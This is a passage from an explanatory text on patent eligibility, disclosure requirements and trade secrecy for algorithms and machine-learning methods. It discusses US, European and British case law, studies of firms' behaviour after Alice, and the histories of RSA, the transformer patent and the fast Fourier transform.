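In chemistry, the first premise holds better for some parts of a dye maker's knowledge than for others. The table gives a rough judgement for the decades after 1877.

| Knowledge | Could a firm keep it secret without a patent? | Did patents reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of a dye on sale | Usually not for long | Yes, often precisely |
| A workable route for making it | Sometimes | Often |
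| Best catalysts and conditions | Often | Often not |
| Skill in running the plant | Yes, until staff left | No |

The premise is most convincing for production processes. A rival could identify a dye without discovering how its maker produced it, and the German law gave the maker a reason to describe the process. A patent that disclosed a dye's structure mostly saved rivals the trouble of analysing a sample. Patents did little to reveal the knowledge that Winthrop and Du Pont lacked, which was the hardest for rivals to obtain by other means.

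## Whether an algorithm can be patented

If the dye works cannot patent its algorithm for calculating the vat temperature, the disclosure bargain gives the firm no reason to describe the algorithm. The premise that patents do not lead firms to disclose algorithms therefore depends partly on patent eligibility, the rules on what kinds of things can be patented.

US law allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". An algorithm is a series of steps, so it looks like a process. But judges have made exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and they treat mathematics as an abstract idea. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) says courts have struggled to turn these exceptions into a workable test.

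The Supreme Court's main reason for the exceptions is that the excluded ideas are "the basic tools of scientific and technological work". A patent on long division would have restricted accountants, engineers and dye makers, even though its inventor never had most of them in mind. Rivals can often invent around a patent on one dye process, but there may be no alternative to a mathematical result.

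Critics answer that other rules already deal with this danger. Long division cannot be patented because it is not new, and a claim that covers far more than the inventor taught fails for lack of enablement, as Amgen's did. If so, the exception matters mainly for mathematical methods that are new, not obvious and fully described. A defender could reply that these are the most important methods to keep free. Judges can also rule on eligibility early in a lawsuit, before the two sides have spent much on experts.

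### From *Benson* to *Alice*

*Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a method for converting binary-coded decimal numbers to ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 is 0101 0011, while in ordinary binary it is 110101. Two Bell Laboratories researchers wanted a patent on the method. The Supreme Court refused because the method had no substantial practical use except on a computer, so a patent on using it there would in effect cover the algorithm itself.

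In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the court allowed a patent on a process that relied on a formula. Manufacturers cure synthetic rubber in a heated mould, and the curing time v depends on the temperature Z:

ln v = CZ + x

Here C depends on the batch of rubber and x on the shape of the mould. Chemists already knew the formula, but workers could not measure the temperature inside the press accurately, so they often cured the rubber for too long or too briefly. The inventors' process measured the temperature constantly, had a computer recalculate the time, and opened the press at the right moment. By five votes to four, the court held that this was an industrial process, not an attempt to patent the formula. The dye works could make the same argument if it claimed the whole process of measuring the raw material, calculating the temperature and heating the vat.

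The Federal Circuit went much further in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998). The patent covered a computer system that pooled the money of several mutual funds and calculated each fund's share every day. The court found the system eligible because a share price is a "useful, concrete and tangible result". Most commercial software produces such a result, so eligibility was no longer much of an obstacle to patenting it.

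The Supreme Court reversed this trend in a series of cases from 2010, ending with *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice held patents on a way of reducing the risk that one party to a trade pays and the other does not. A computer tracked what each party could afford, approved only trades they could cover, and instructed their banks to complete them at the end of the day. Ten Federal Circuit judges had split evenly on whether Alice could patent the computer system, as Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2022), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, recount. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Alice, using a two-step test:

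1. Is the claim directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon? If not, it is eligible.
2. If so, does the rest of the claim add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into something eligible?

Using a trusted intermediary to settle trades was an old idea, and doing it on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. But the court did not define "abstract idea", so inventors could not easily tell which other patents might be invalidated.

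### Machine learning and the two-step test

Many software patents remained valid after *Alice*. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit allowed claims to a new kind of database table because they improved how the computer itself worked. In *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), it allowed claims to a method for automatically matching animated characters' lips to speech. Applicants therefore try to show that they have improved a technology rather than merely used a computer to carry out an idea.

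Machine learning fits this distinction awkwardly, because a company can use a standard method to do something nobody has done before. Recentive Analytics held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up network maps, which determine what television stations show in different places, and sued Fox for infringing them. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit held the patents ineligible because they only applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp. A Case of First Impression* (2025) describes this as the court's first ruling on whether such uses can be patented. Recentive pointed out that it trained its models repeatedly and updated them as conditions changed, but the court regarded this as part of how all machine learning works. The court added that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements"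 in other cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal on 8 December 2025.

The Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* reproduces Recentive's two main objections. One was that the judges were really asking whether its models were new, which is a matter for the novelty and obviousness rules. This objection has some merit, since a dye works can patent a new use of a known metal salt without having invented the salt.

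Recentive also argued that the judges had turned eligibility into an enablement test by looking for the steps that produced an improvement. The judges' approach may be poor legal reasoning, but it is not obviously bad for disclosure, because a patent that claimed machine learning for television schedules without giving such steps would teach a programmer very little.

Five months after *Recentive*, the US patent office ruled in favour of a training method in *Ex parte Desjardins*. According to Palmieri's *USPTO Appeals Review Panel Vacates PTAB Section 101 Rejection*, the application belongs to the AI company DeepMind and addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from an earlier one. DeepMind's method adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to suit the new task while protecting its performance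 on the old one. DeepMind researchers described a method of this kind in a journal in 2017, so the case affects who may use it more than who knows about it.

The patent office's appeal board had rejected DeepMind's claims as abstract mathematics on an ordinary computer. On 26 September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection. According to Kim's *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), the panel reasoned that the claims did contain mathematics but used it to improve how the model itself worked, and that the method also needed less storage and a less complex system. The panel called the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure "the traditional and appropriate tools to limit patent protection" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well*, 2025). The decision on eligibility did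 not give DeepMind a patent, because the board had also upheld a rejection for obviousness (Mondaq, *USPTO Review Panel Backs Off on AI Patent Eligibility in Recent Appeal*).

The office made the decision precedential in November 2025, so examiners must follow it. In December Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, revised the examiners' manual to match. Applicants must describe an improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it. The claim must also include the steps that produce the improvement. By February 2026 the office was treating AI applications more favourably than it had in years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026).

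Judges do not have to agree with the patent office, however, and Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* describes some tension between *Recentive* and the office's later guidance. The two decisions are compatible on their facts, since DeepMind claimed a better way of training and Recentive did not. But a company could get a patent from a friendly examiner and lose it in court years later, after the patent has made the method public. The new guidance makes a patent easier to get, but the chance that the patent holds up, θ in the simple model of secrecy and patents, still depends on the courts.

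### The bill in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute. Members of both parties reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) in May 2025. It would replace the exceptions that judges have created with a list in the statute. The list would still exclude a mathematical formula that is not part of an invention, according to the National Law Review's *New Administration, Same Patent Reform Bill* (2025). The rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure would stay the same. An optimiser that trains a neural network might well count as part of an invention, so the bill would probably help companies patent training methods but not pure mathematics.

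The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on patent eligibility on 14 July 2026. C4IP, an advocacy group co-chaired by two former heads of the patent office, argued in its *Letter RE Hearing on Patent Eligibility* (2026) that researchers and investors were abandoning promising inventions because they could not rely on patents. Other witnesses thought US innovation was thriving without reform, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Some senators worried that the bill would raise healthcare costs, because it would also make more diagnostic tests and genetic inventions eligible for patents. The bill was still a proposal on 19 November, when Crane (2026) discussed it in *PERA*.

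### Technical character in Europe and Britain

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs, but only "as such". European examiners therefore ask whether an invention has technical character. In *G 1/19* (2021), a case about simulating how pedestrians move through a building, the European Patent Office's highest appeal body endorsed an approach with three stages:

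1. The claim must have some technical character. Any physical hardware is enough, even an ordinary computer.
2. Examiners filter out features that do not contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole.
3. They judge whether what remains is new and inventive.

Almost any program passes the first stage, but an inventor whose only advance is mathematical may have nothing left to support a patent by the third. As in the second step of *Alice*, examiners set aside the abstract part and consider what remains. The main difference is that mathematics counts in Europe if it serves a technical purpose. The European office's guidelines give the example of a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats.

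British courts had used a different test since 2006. They asked at the outset whether the invention made a new technical contribution, which mixed eligibility with novelty. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this test on 11 February 2026 in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). Emotional Perception wanted to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music, videos or text likely to produce a similar emotional response to something the user already likes. A hearing officer at the patent office had refused the application, the High Court had overturned the refusal, and the Court of Appeal had restored it.

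The Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. But the company's system also needed hardware, so it was not a program "as such" and passed the first stage. The company won its appeal but did not establish that it could have a patent. The judges sent the application back to the hearing officer for the second stage, which nobody had applied in Britain before.

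### Three algorithms put to the tests

Whether an algorithm can be patented depends as much on the wording of the claim as on the kind of algorithm. The table shows two ways of claiming each of three inventions. The predictions are for the United States and are rough, since courts often disagree about such cases.

| Invention | Claim that would probably fail | Claim with a better chance |
|---|---|---|
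| A new sorting method | The steps for putting any list in order on a computer | A database that uses the steps to reduce the memory it needs |
| A new optimiser | The formula, for any numerical problem | A way of training neural networks that uses the formula to save memory |
| A trained model for a new kind of data | Training a standard network on photographs of froth to predict spoiled batches | Using each prediction to cool the vat before the batch spoils |

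A clerk could carry out the sorting steps with a box of index cards, so an examiner would probably call them a mental process or mathematics. The database claim resembles *Enfish*, but the inventor must write the improvement into the claim, not just the specification. In *Intellectual Ventures v. Symantec* (2016), the Federal Circuit rejected claims to an email filter partly because they contained nothing that would produce the advantages the patent's owner described.

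In Europe, both sorting claims would pass the first stage. At the second, examiners would not count greater speed that came only from better mathematics. They would be more likely to count a method designed around how a particular processor stores and retrieves data.

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. The simplest one is:

new w = old w − ηg

Here w is a parameter, g measures how the network's error changes as w increases, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Better optimisers also use earlier adjustments, which requires memory. Such a rule is as mathematical as Benson's conversion method. After *Desjardins*, however, a US examiner would probably accept a claim to training networks with it if the specification explained the saving in memory. The inventor might be less likely to get a patent in Europe, because training a network is not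 necessarily a technical purpose. The application would be stronger if the inventor had designed the optimiser for particular hardware or used it to train a network for a technical task.

The froth model could give the opposite result. Software that captures the foreman's judgement is commercially valuable, but under *Recentive*, applying standard machine learning to photographs of froth is not enough for a patent. Adding a step that cools the vat in response would make the claim more like *Diehr*. In Europe, controlling a chemical process is a clear technical purpose, so examiners would count the model's contribution and then ask whether it was obvious. A general improvement in machine learning may therefore be easier to patent in the United States than in Europe, while the reverse may be true of an industrial use.

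General improvements matter most to the disclosure bargain because researchers in many fields can use them. How much detail a software patent must give about such an improvement is a separate question.

### What firms did after *Alice*

*Alice* is useful to economists because it suddenly weakened some patents but not others. If patents had been leading companies to disclose their software methods, the companies that lost protection should have become more secretive.

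Acikalin and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish 33,734 applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice* from applications that succeeded after the ruling. The model classified about 80% of a test sample correctly. They then used it to score 642,678 patents granted in the 20 years before *Alice*, in the same technical categories as the rejected applications. About 17% of these would probably have lost protection if challenged.

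This let the researchers estimate how much of each company's patent portfolio was at risk, relative to its sales. They compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 for 3,444 public companies, 1,035 with affected patents and 2,409 of their competitors. They counted a company as small if its assets were below the median for firms selling similar products.

Companies more exposed to the ruling cut back on patenting, whatever their size. The researchers estimate that by 2017 it was preventing at least 3,237 patents a year in the 20 most affected technical areas. The table shows other changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

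| Measure | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patenting | Down 13.4% | Down 9.4% |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements in annual reports | Up 45.6% | No clear change |
| Research spending relative to sales | Up 76.7% | No clear change |
| Similarity of rivals' products to their own | Up 28.1% | No clear change |
| Operating margin | Down 27.5 percentage points | No clear change |

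Small companies also faced about twice as much entry by venture-backed startups. Acikalin and colleagues think the small companies spent more on research to escape this competition. Large companies faced fewer patent lawsuits and their sales grew faster, perhaps because they could now use smaller rivals' ideas without buying those rivals or paying for licences.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The reported standard deviation of exposure, 0.025, is too small to fit the reported percentiles. This may be a misprint, but the percentages in the table depend on it. Research spending is measured as a share of sales, so the ratio can rise because sales are weak. The researchers also counted paragraphs that mention non-disclosure agreements, not the agreements themselves or the methods they protected, so the count could have risen because companies described their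 existing precautions at greater length to reassure investors.

Risch (2022), in *From Patents to Secrets*, looked for the same shift in court records. A company that sues for patent infringement can also accuse the defendant of taking its trade secrets. Risch compared how often plaintiffs did so before and after the Supreme Court began restricting patent eligibility in 2010. Companies that sold products or services and held software patents became 50% more likely to add a trade secret claim. Other plaintiffs showed no increase, so general growth in trade secret litigation, for example after the federal act of 2016, is an unlikely explanation.

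Risch's study is good evidence that companies came to rely more on trade secret law, but weaker evidence that they disclosed less. The companies in it still had patents to sue over, so an inventor who avoided patents and kept the method secret would not appear. A company might also have had the same secrets all along and mentioned them in court only when its patents became less reliable.

Company lawyers described a similar change five years after the ruling. Managing IP's *Alice five years on* reports that many companies were choosing trade secrecy without first applying for a patent when they doubted that an invention was eligible.

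Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A rabbit hole to innovation land*, found that *Alice* had no negative effect on software research or the value of software patents, although critics had predicted that software companies would do less research. They conclude that the ruling encouraged innovation by restricting broad, vague patents and discouraging companies from accumulating too many patents. Acikalin and colleagues also found no fall in research, but they are more worried about small companies, whose profits and market values fell.

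Ganglmair and Reimers, in their study of state trade secret laws, had to assume that firms kept inventing at about the same rate. There is some evidence that software companies did so after *Alice*. If research continued while patenting fell, patents were disclosing a smaller share of its results, though companies may have published some of the rest.

Still, eligibility cannot be the only reason software companies make little use of patents. Cost already deterred many software startups from patenting in the 2008 Berkeley survey, six years before *Alice*, and a law that made every algorithm eligible would not make patents cheaper.

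## What a software patent reveals

An inventor who patents an algorithm still has to describe it. The US enablement standard is the same for software as for dyes, but courts have usually assumed that a skilled programmer needs little guidance to write the program. A patent can therefore meet the standard without including any of the program's code.

### Describing what a program does

The Federal Circuit's *Northern Telecom, Inc. v. Datapoint Corp* (1990) concerned a terminal for typing business records onto cassette tape. The operator filled in a form on a screen, and the machine checked some of the entries before storing them. The trial judge held many of the patent's claims invalid because it did not include the software that ran the terminal. The appeal judges disagreed, because experts for both sides had testified that an experienced programmer could write a suitable program without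 unreasonable effort. They quoted an earlier opinion that called turning a complete idea into computer language "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer".

The owner did not have to disclose the program, but it still lost some claims for concealing its best mode. The specification recommended ordinary audio cassettes, although the company was buying custom-made tape.

*Fonar Corp. v. General Elec. Co.* (Federal Circuit, 1997) concerned a patent on a way for a medical scanner to take images at several angles in one scan. The patent left out two software routines that the inventors considered the best way to do this. One inventor testified that the code ran to several hundred pages and worked only on Fonar's machines, so readers would learn more from a description of what it had to do. The court agreed and held that describing the functions of software is generally enough to satisfy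 the best mode rule.

Coherent had made a similar argument about its laser brazing cycle and lost. The judges in *Fonar* thought a competent programmer could write the missing code, whereas Spectra-Physics had been unable to make a reliable joint.

Courts have occasionally required patents to disclose more. In *White v. Vega* (1983), a patent on a control system for machine tools depended on a translation program that the owner kept as a trade secret. The court held the patent invalid because writing a substitute would have taken one and a half to two person-years. But according to *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming* (Lemley, 2013), later decisions have overwhelmingly reached the opposite result.

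The courts' assumption is reasonable for a program that checks whether a form is complete, but much less safe for machine learning. Suppose the dye works patents its model for predicting spoiled batches, and the instruction in the specification is to train a neural network on photographs of froth. A programmer could write the code in a morning and still not know how many photographs to take, or which ones make the predictions reliable.

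In 2020, a European Patent Office appeal board refused an application for an invention that used a neural network to help estimate how much blood the heart pumps (case T 161/18). The applicant said only that the training data should cover a wide range of patients, and the board found that a reader could not tell from this which data would work.

### Claiming a result instead of a method

A separate US rule applies when an inventor claims part of an invention by its function, as in "means for fastening". The Supreme Court rejected such claims in 1946. In 1952 Congress allowed them again, but limited each one to the method or structure described in the specification and its equivalents. If the specification describes no such method or structure, the claim is invalid.

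The Federal Circuit's *Aristocrat Technologies Australia PTY Ltd. v. International Game Technology & IGT* (2008) applied this rule to a patent on a slot machine that let players choose which positions on the screen could form a winning combination. The patent claimed a "control means" for running the game, which the specification described only as a standard microprocessor with "appropriate programming".

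Aristocrat pointed to an equation in the claim. If a player selects k₁ positions in the first column, k₂ in the second and so on, the number of possible winning arrangements is:

k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ

The court replied that this equation gives the result of the calculation but no steps for using it to run the game. Aristocrat also argued that any skilled programmer could supply the steps. The judges said that might satisfy enablement, but this rule is meant to limit the claim to a particular way of performing the function. They held the claims invalid, although they confirmed that an inventor need not include source code.

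Lemley complained that inventors could escape the rule by changing a few words. Courts would limit "means for calculating an alarm limit" to the calculation described in the specification. But if the inventor wrote "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit", courts treated the computer as sufficient structure, and the claim covered every way of doing the calculation. He compared this to a drug company claiming any arrangement of atoms that cures cancer.

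Lemley cites a study of litigated software patents by Colleen Chien and Aashish Karkhanis. They estimated that functional claims appeared in all the patents held by patent trolls, companies that sue over patents without making products, and in half of the others. Among the patents with functional claims, 40% had specifications that described only functions. The rest included at least some code or structure. Litigated patents may not be typical of software patents.

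Doubts about patent eligibility may have made the problem worse. The legal scholar Robin Feldman, whom Lemley quotes, argues that inventors avoided mathematics in their applications so that judges would not dismiss their inventions as mere algorithms. An applicant might write "applying a statistical model" and leave out the formula. The rule against patenting mathematics, which was meant to keep it free for everyone, could have encouraged inventors to hide the mathematics they used.

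Lemley mainly worries that these patents cover too much, but his remedy would also improve disclosure. He wants courts to limit every functional software claim to the algorithms in the specification and their equivalents. An inventor who wanted broad protection would then have to describe several algorithms. The blog post *More on Lemley and Software Patents* (2012) gives the example of an online shop that sorts products by relevance. The inventor could claim "sorting" in general, because programmers already know many ways to sort a list, but would have to disclose the new method of scoring relevance.

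The Federal Circuit moved some way towards this position in *Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC* (2015). The patent covered software for online classes, including a "distributed learning control module" that coordinated the system. The court decided that "module" was another word for "means", and held those claims invalid because the specification gave no algorithm for the coordination. Judge Pauline Newman dissented from the new approach because she thought applicants should be able to choose whether the rule applied by using or avoiding the word "means", and that nobody would now know which claims the rule covered until a court decided.

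Some patent lawyers object to separating a program's function from its method. *Limiting Functional Claiming for Software Patents*, a post on a patent law firm's blog, calls Lemley's proposal unworkable because software is functional at every level, down to the instructions a processor carries out. But two algorithms can reach the same result in different ways, even though each step can be described as a smaller function. Lemley points out that Google's search engine did the same job as its predecessors by a better method.

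The more practical reply is that skilled programmers can fill the gaps themselves. This may well support a patent's validity, but it does little to defend the disclosure bargain, because a programmer who can supply the missing algorithm unaided did not learn it from the patent. And if the inventor's algorithm is better than the one the programmer would write, the specification has left out the part most worth learning.

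Even under *Williamson*, a few sentences of prose or a flow chart can be enough to disclose an algorithm. The rule also doesn't apply to a claim that sets out definite steps. A company that patents a training method might therefore have to disclose the steps but be able to keep secret much of the tuning that makes them work well.

### Copyright without publication

A software company can also get legal protection without disclosing how its program works. Copyright covers a program as soon as somebody writes it. It forbids copying the code, but a rival who works out the underlying algorithm may use it in a new program.

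US owners normally have to register their copyright before they can sue, and registration involves depositing part of the code with the Copyright Office. For a long program this is usually the first and last 25 pages. The owner may black out trade secrets as long as most of the deposited code stays visible, or may deposit only the first and last ten pages with nothing blacked out. Either deposit could easily leave out the algorithm that matters.

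Company-owned code can stay in copyright for 95 years after publication, far longer than a patent lasts. Outsiders may be unable to see it even when they have a strong reason to. Katyal (2019) writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that US courts too often refuse to let criminal defendants examine the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

### Infringement inside a data centre

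To enforce a patent, its owner has to find out who is using the invention. Fonar could do this because General Electric was selling its own scanners. Fonar's expert studied the machines' technical literature, specifications and drawings, and a jury awarded about $62 million for 600 infringing scanners.

A training method is much easier to hide. If a company patents an optimiser that halves the memory needed to train a neural network, a rival can use it inside its own data centre and sell access to the finished model. Customers see only the model's answers, which might be much the same with another optimiser.

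The company could sue and ask the court to order the rival to hand over its code, but it first needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. Even then the rival may resist. In *Northern Telecom*, Datapoint withheld its source code despite a court order, then tried to use extracts in its defence near the end of the trial. The judge refused to admit the extracts.

A patent on a training method is even harder to enforce when the training happens abroad. A US process patent can block imports of goods made abroad with the process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this protection covers physical goods, not information. The patent may therefore not stop a company from training a model abroad and letting American customers use it over the internet.

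In the simple model of secrecy and patents, all this lowers θ, the chance that a patent holds up. Suppose a patent on a training method has a 50% chance of surviving in court, and its owner has a 20% chance of detecting and proving infringement. Then θ is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and secrecy is the better choice if the company expects the secret to last more than about 11 months. If the chance of detecting and proving infringement were 80%, θ would be 0.4, and secrecy would be better only if the company expected the secret to last more than five years.

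These numbers are illustrative, and some AI inventions are much easier to spot. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine how its layers fit together, but this reveals far less about how the developer trained it. Companies also sometimes describe their methods in papers. A patent is therefore likely to be more useful for the design of a published model than for the process that produced it.

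### RSA: one algorithm found twice

RSA is a method of encryption that lets people send secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with another number, e. The sender turns a message M, written as a number smaller than n, into a coded message C:

C = Mᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient recovers the message with a private number, d:

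M = Cᵈ mod n

The recipient chooses d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. The sender encrypts the message 4 as 31, and the recipient turns 31 back into 4. An eavesdropper who factored n into p and q could calculate d, but factoring is easy for 33 and extremely hard when the primes have hundreds of digits.

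Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a version of this method in 1973, but GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the method independently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They drew on a 1976 paper in which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman explained what such a system would need to do.

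The MIT researchers circulated a memo in April 1977, and *Scientific American* described their method in August. MIT applied for a patent in December, and the full paper appeared in February 1978. Under the rules of the time, the patent office kept the application secret until it granted the patent in September 1983. By then, programmers had been able to learn the same method from the paper for more than five years.

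The patent therefore added almost nothing to public knowledge of the algorithm. The hope of a patent does not seem to have persuaded the researchers to publish either, since they circulated the memo eight months before MIT applied. Because they published first, MIT could not get a patent in most other countries. Foreign programmers could use RSA freely, while Americans generally needed a licence until September 2000.

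Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded a company to sell encryption products, and the patent's exclusive rights probably also helped it attract investment. The patent was clear by the standards of *Aristocrat*, because it defined the "encoding means" it claimed with the RSA formula, which a programmer could implement directly.

GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of the method by about four years, although the agency said nothing for 24. This fits the *Kewanee* majority's view that secrecy mainly delays progress. But one case is weak support, and the known cases are a biased sample, because the public might still not know about an algorithm that GCHQ found and nobody rediscovered. A stronger patent system would hardly have sped up disclosure, because an intelligence agency has reasons for secrecy that the benefits of a patent cannot outweigh.

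### The transformer: a paper and a patent

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. Its central operation, called attention, combines information from different words in a text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each word has a row of numbers in each of the tables Q, K and V. The network compares a word's row in Q with every row in K, which gives a score for each pair of words. It divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a row in K, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the rows in V.

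Google researchers published the design in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, a few weeks after Google filed its first patent application. The US patent office published the full application in November 2018 and granted the patent in October 2019.

| What a reader would need | 2017 paper | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention formula and arrangement of layers | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Names public sets of translated sentences | General description |
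| Optimiser settings | Exact values and a formula for the step size | Suggests standard optimisers |
| Hardware and training time | Eight processors, 12 hours for the smaller model | No |
| Test results | Yes | No |
| Working code | Link to Google's code | No |

A competent team could rebuild Google's translation model from the paper and check its results against the published scores. With the patent alone, the team could build the same kind of network but would have to find good settings by experiment. The patent may well still meet the enablement requirement, because tuning a network is routine work for specialists. It suggests more uses than the paper, including speech recognition and medical diagnosis, but gives few details of how to make them work.

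Google's patent application was also published too late for rivals to learn much from it. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was based on the transformer, in June 2018, five months before the application became public.

The patent appears to have earned Google little or nothing from those rivals. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on AI start-ups, quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla as saying that nobody has paid Google for the technology. This is one researcher's remark rather than evidence from licensing records, and the patent may still deter companies from suing Google.

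Hidden infringement cannot be the main explanation here, because many companies openly say that their models are transformers, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer". But the patent's main claim requires both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output, while GPT models use only a decoder. Google later patented a decoder-only version. It had also released its transformer code under a licence that lets people use the patents covering that code. Any lawsuit would also have risked a ruling that the invention was an abstract idea.

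Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher quoted in the same report, contrasts this with the drug industry, where a company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. Ahmed thinks AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance.

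## Why AI companies published without patents, and why they publish less

Google patented the transformer but seems to have earned little or nothing from rivals who used it. Other companies published methods with no plan to charge for them. When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It released its first language model, GPT-1, with the code and trained parameters, or weights. Companies that did this must have expected to benefit from publishing in some way that did not depend on excluding rivals.

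### Researchers who wanted a public record

University researchers build their careers on publications. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how US technology companies hired many AI researchers from universities in the mid-2010s and let them go on publishing. Companies promised them this freedom along with higher pay, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Researchers with a public record can show other employers what they have done and return to a university more easily.

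Letting staff publish can also save the employer money. Among the offers made to young biologists who had several, jobs with more freedom to do and publish science tended to pay less, after accounting for the fact that more capable candidates get better offers. Roach and Sauermann (2011), in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. Scientists who hoped to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued papers mainly as a way to get a better job, and more capable and better-trained scientists also wanted more.

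If AI researchers are similar, a rich company can pay many of them not to publish, although the ones it most wants may be the most expensive. The leading AI companies have the money. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes offers of shares that can turn early employees into billionaires. A company also has less reason to allow publication if every leading company restricts it, because researchers who dislike the restrictions then have fewer places to go.

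### Reputation, tools and complementary products

A company can use papers to show that it is good at research. ServiceNow, a business software company, has a research group that helps convince potential customers and recruits that the company is serious about AI, according to Hemmadi. A company with a famous product needs this less. Credit also goes mainly to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who expects a rival to publish soon has a reason to hurry. That pressure eases once rivals stop publishing, so secrecy at one company can encourage secrecy at others.

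Publishing can also persuade outsiders to build on a company's tools. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", which makes it easier for Meta to add other people's innovations to its products. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes this as an example of openness serving a commercial strategy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, developed a language model called Aya with thousands of independent researchers and released the model and its training data. Cohere also used what it learned to improve the model it sells. The benefit is smaller when outsiders contribute little or use the tools mainly to build competing products.

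A complement is a product that people want more of when another product becomes cheaper or better. Computer chips and cloud services are complements to AI software, so a cloud company can profit from a published training method even if everybody uses it for free. Google's openness led customers to use its specialised AI servers, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. But if a cloud company also sells access to its own AI model, publishing the method helps its competitors in that business. A company that sells only a model may have no complement to profit from.

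### IBM and the fast Fourier transform

A company may also publish a method to prevent anyone else from patenting it. The fast Fourier transform, one of the most widely used algorithms in computing, looks like an early example. A Fourier transform separates a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Calculating one directly from N measurements takes about N² operations. The statistician John Tukey showed that if N = a × b, splitting the calculation into smaller ones reduces this to about N(a + b). Repeating the split brings the total down to something proportional to N log N. For 1,024 measurements, the approximate numbers of operations are:

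- Direct calculation: 1,024² = 1,048,576
- One split, with a = b = 32: 1,024 × 64 = 65,536
- Repeated splits: 1,024 × log₂ 1,024 = 10,240

*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) describes how IBM came to publish the algorithm. The physicist Richard Garwin heard about the idea from John Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's scientific advisers. Garwin wanted to use it to detect nuclear tests from seismic records, and persuaded James Cooley, a new employee at IBM's research centre, to program it. A patent attorney who attended the centre's mathematics seminars suggested that IBM might be able to patent the algorithm. Cooley asked Tukey whether the idea was new, and Tukey pointed to earlier papers, one of which contained a very similar method.

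At a meeting that followed, somebody suggested putting the algorithm in the public domain. Two of Cooley's colleagues would design a device to carry out the calculation, and Cooley would publish a paper with a footnote about them and the device. The paper, by Cooley and Tukey, appeared in April 1965.

The device was presumably included in the paper to create prior art against anyone who tried to patent a machine for doing the calculation. That would make the paper a defensive publication, but Cooley does not mention fearing a rival's patent. IBM also had a weak case for a patent of its own, because the idea might not have been new and Tukey did not work there.

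IBM had other reasons to publish. It sold computers, and the algorithm made them useful for calculations that had been too slow. The company ran full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* about results obtained with the algorithm. Cooley and Tukey also received the credit, although the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had found the method more than a century earlier. Cooley thought they were credited partly because most people first saw the method in their paper. Gordon Sande, one of Tukey's students, had written a paper on a related version, but after hearing about theirs he did not publish it in its original form.

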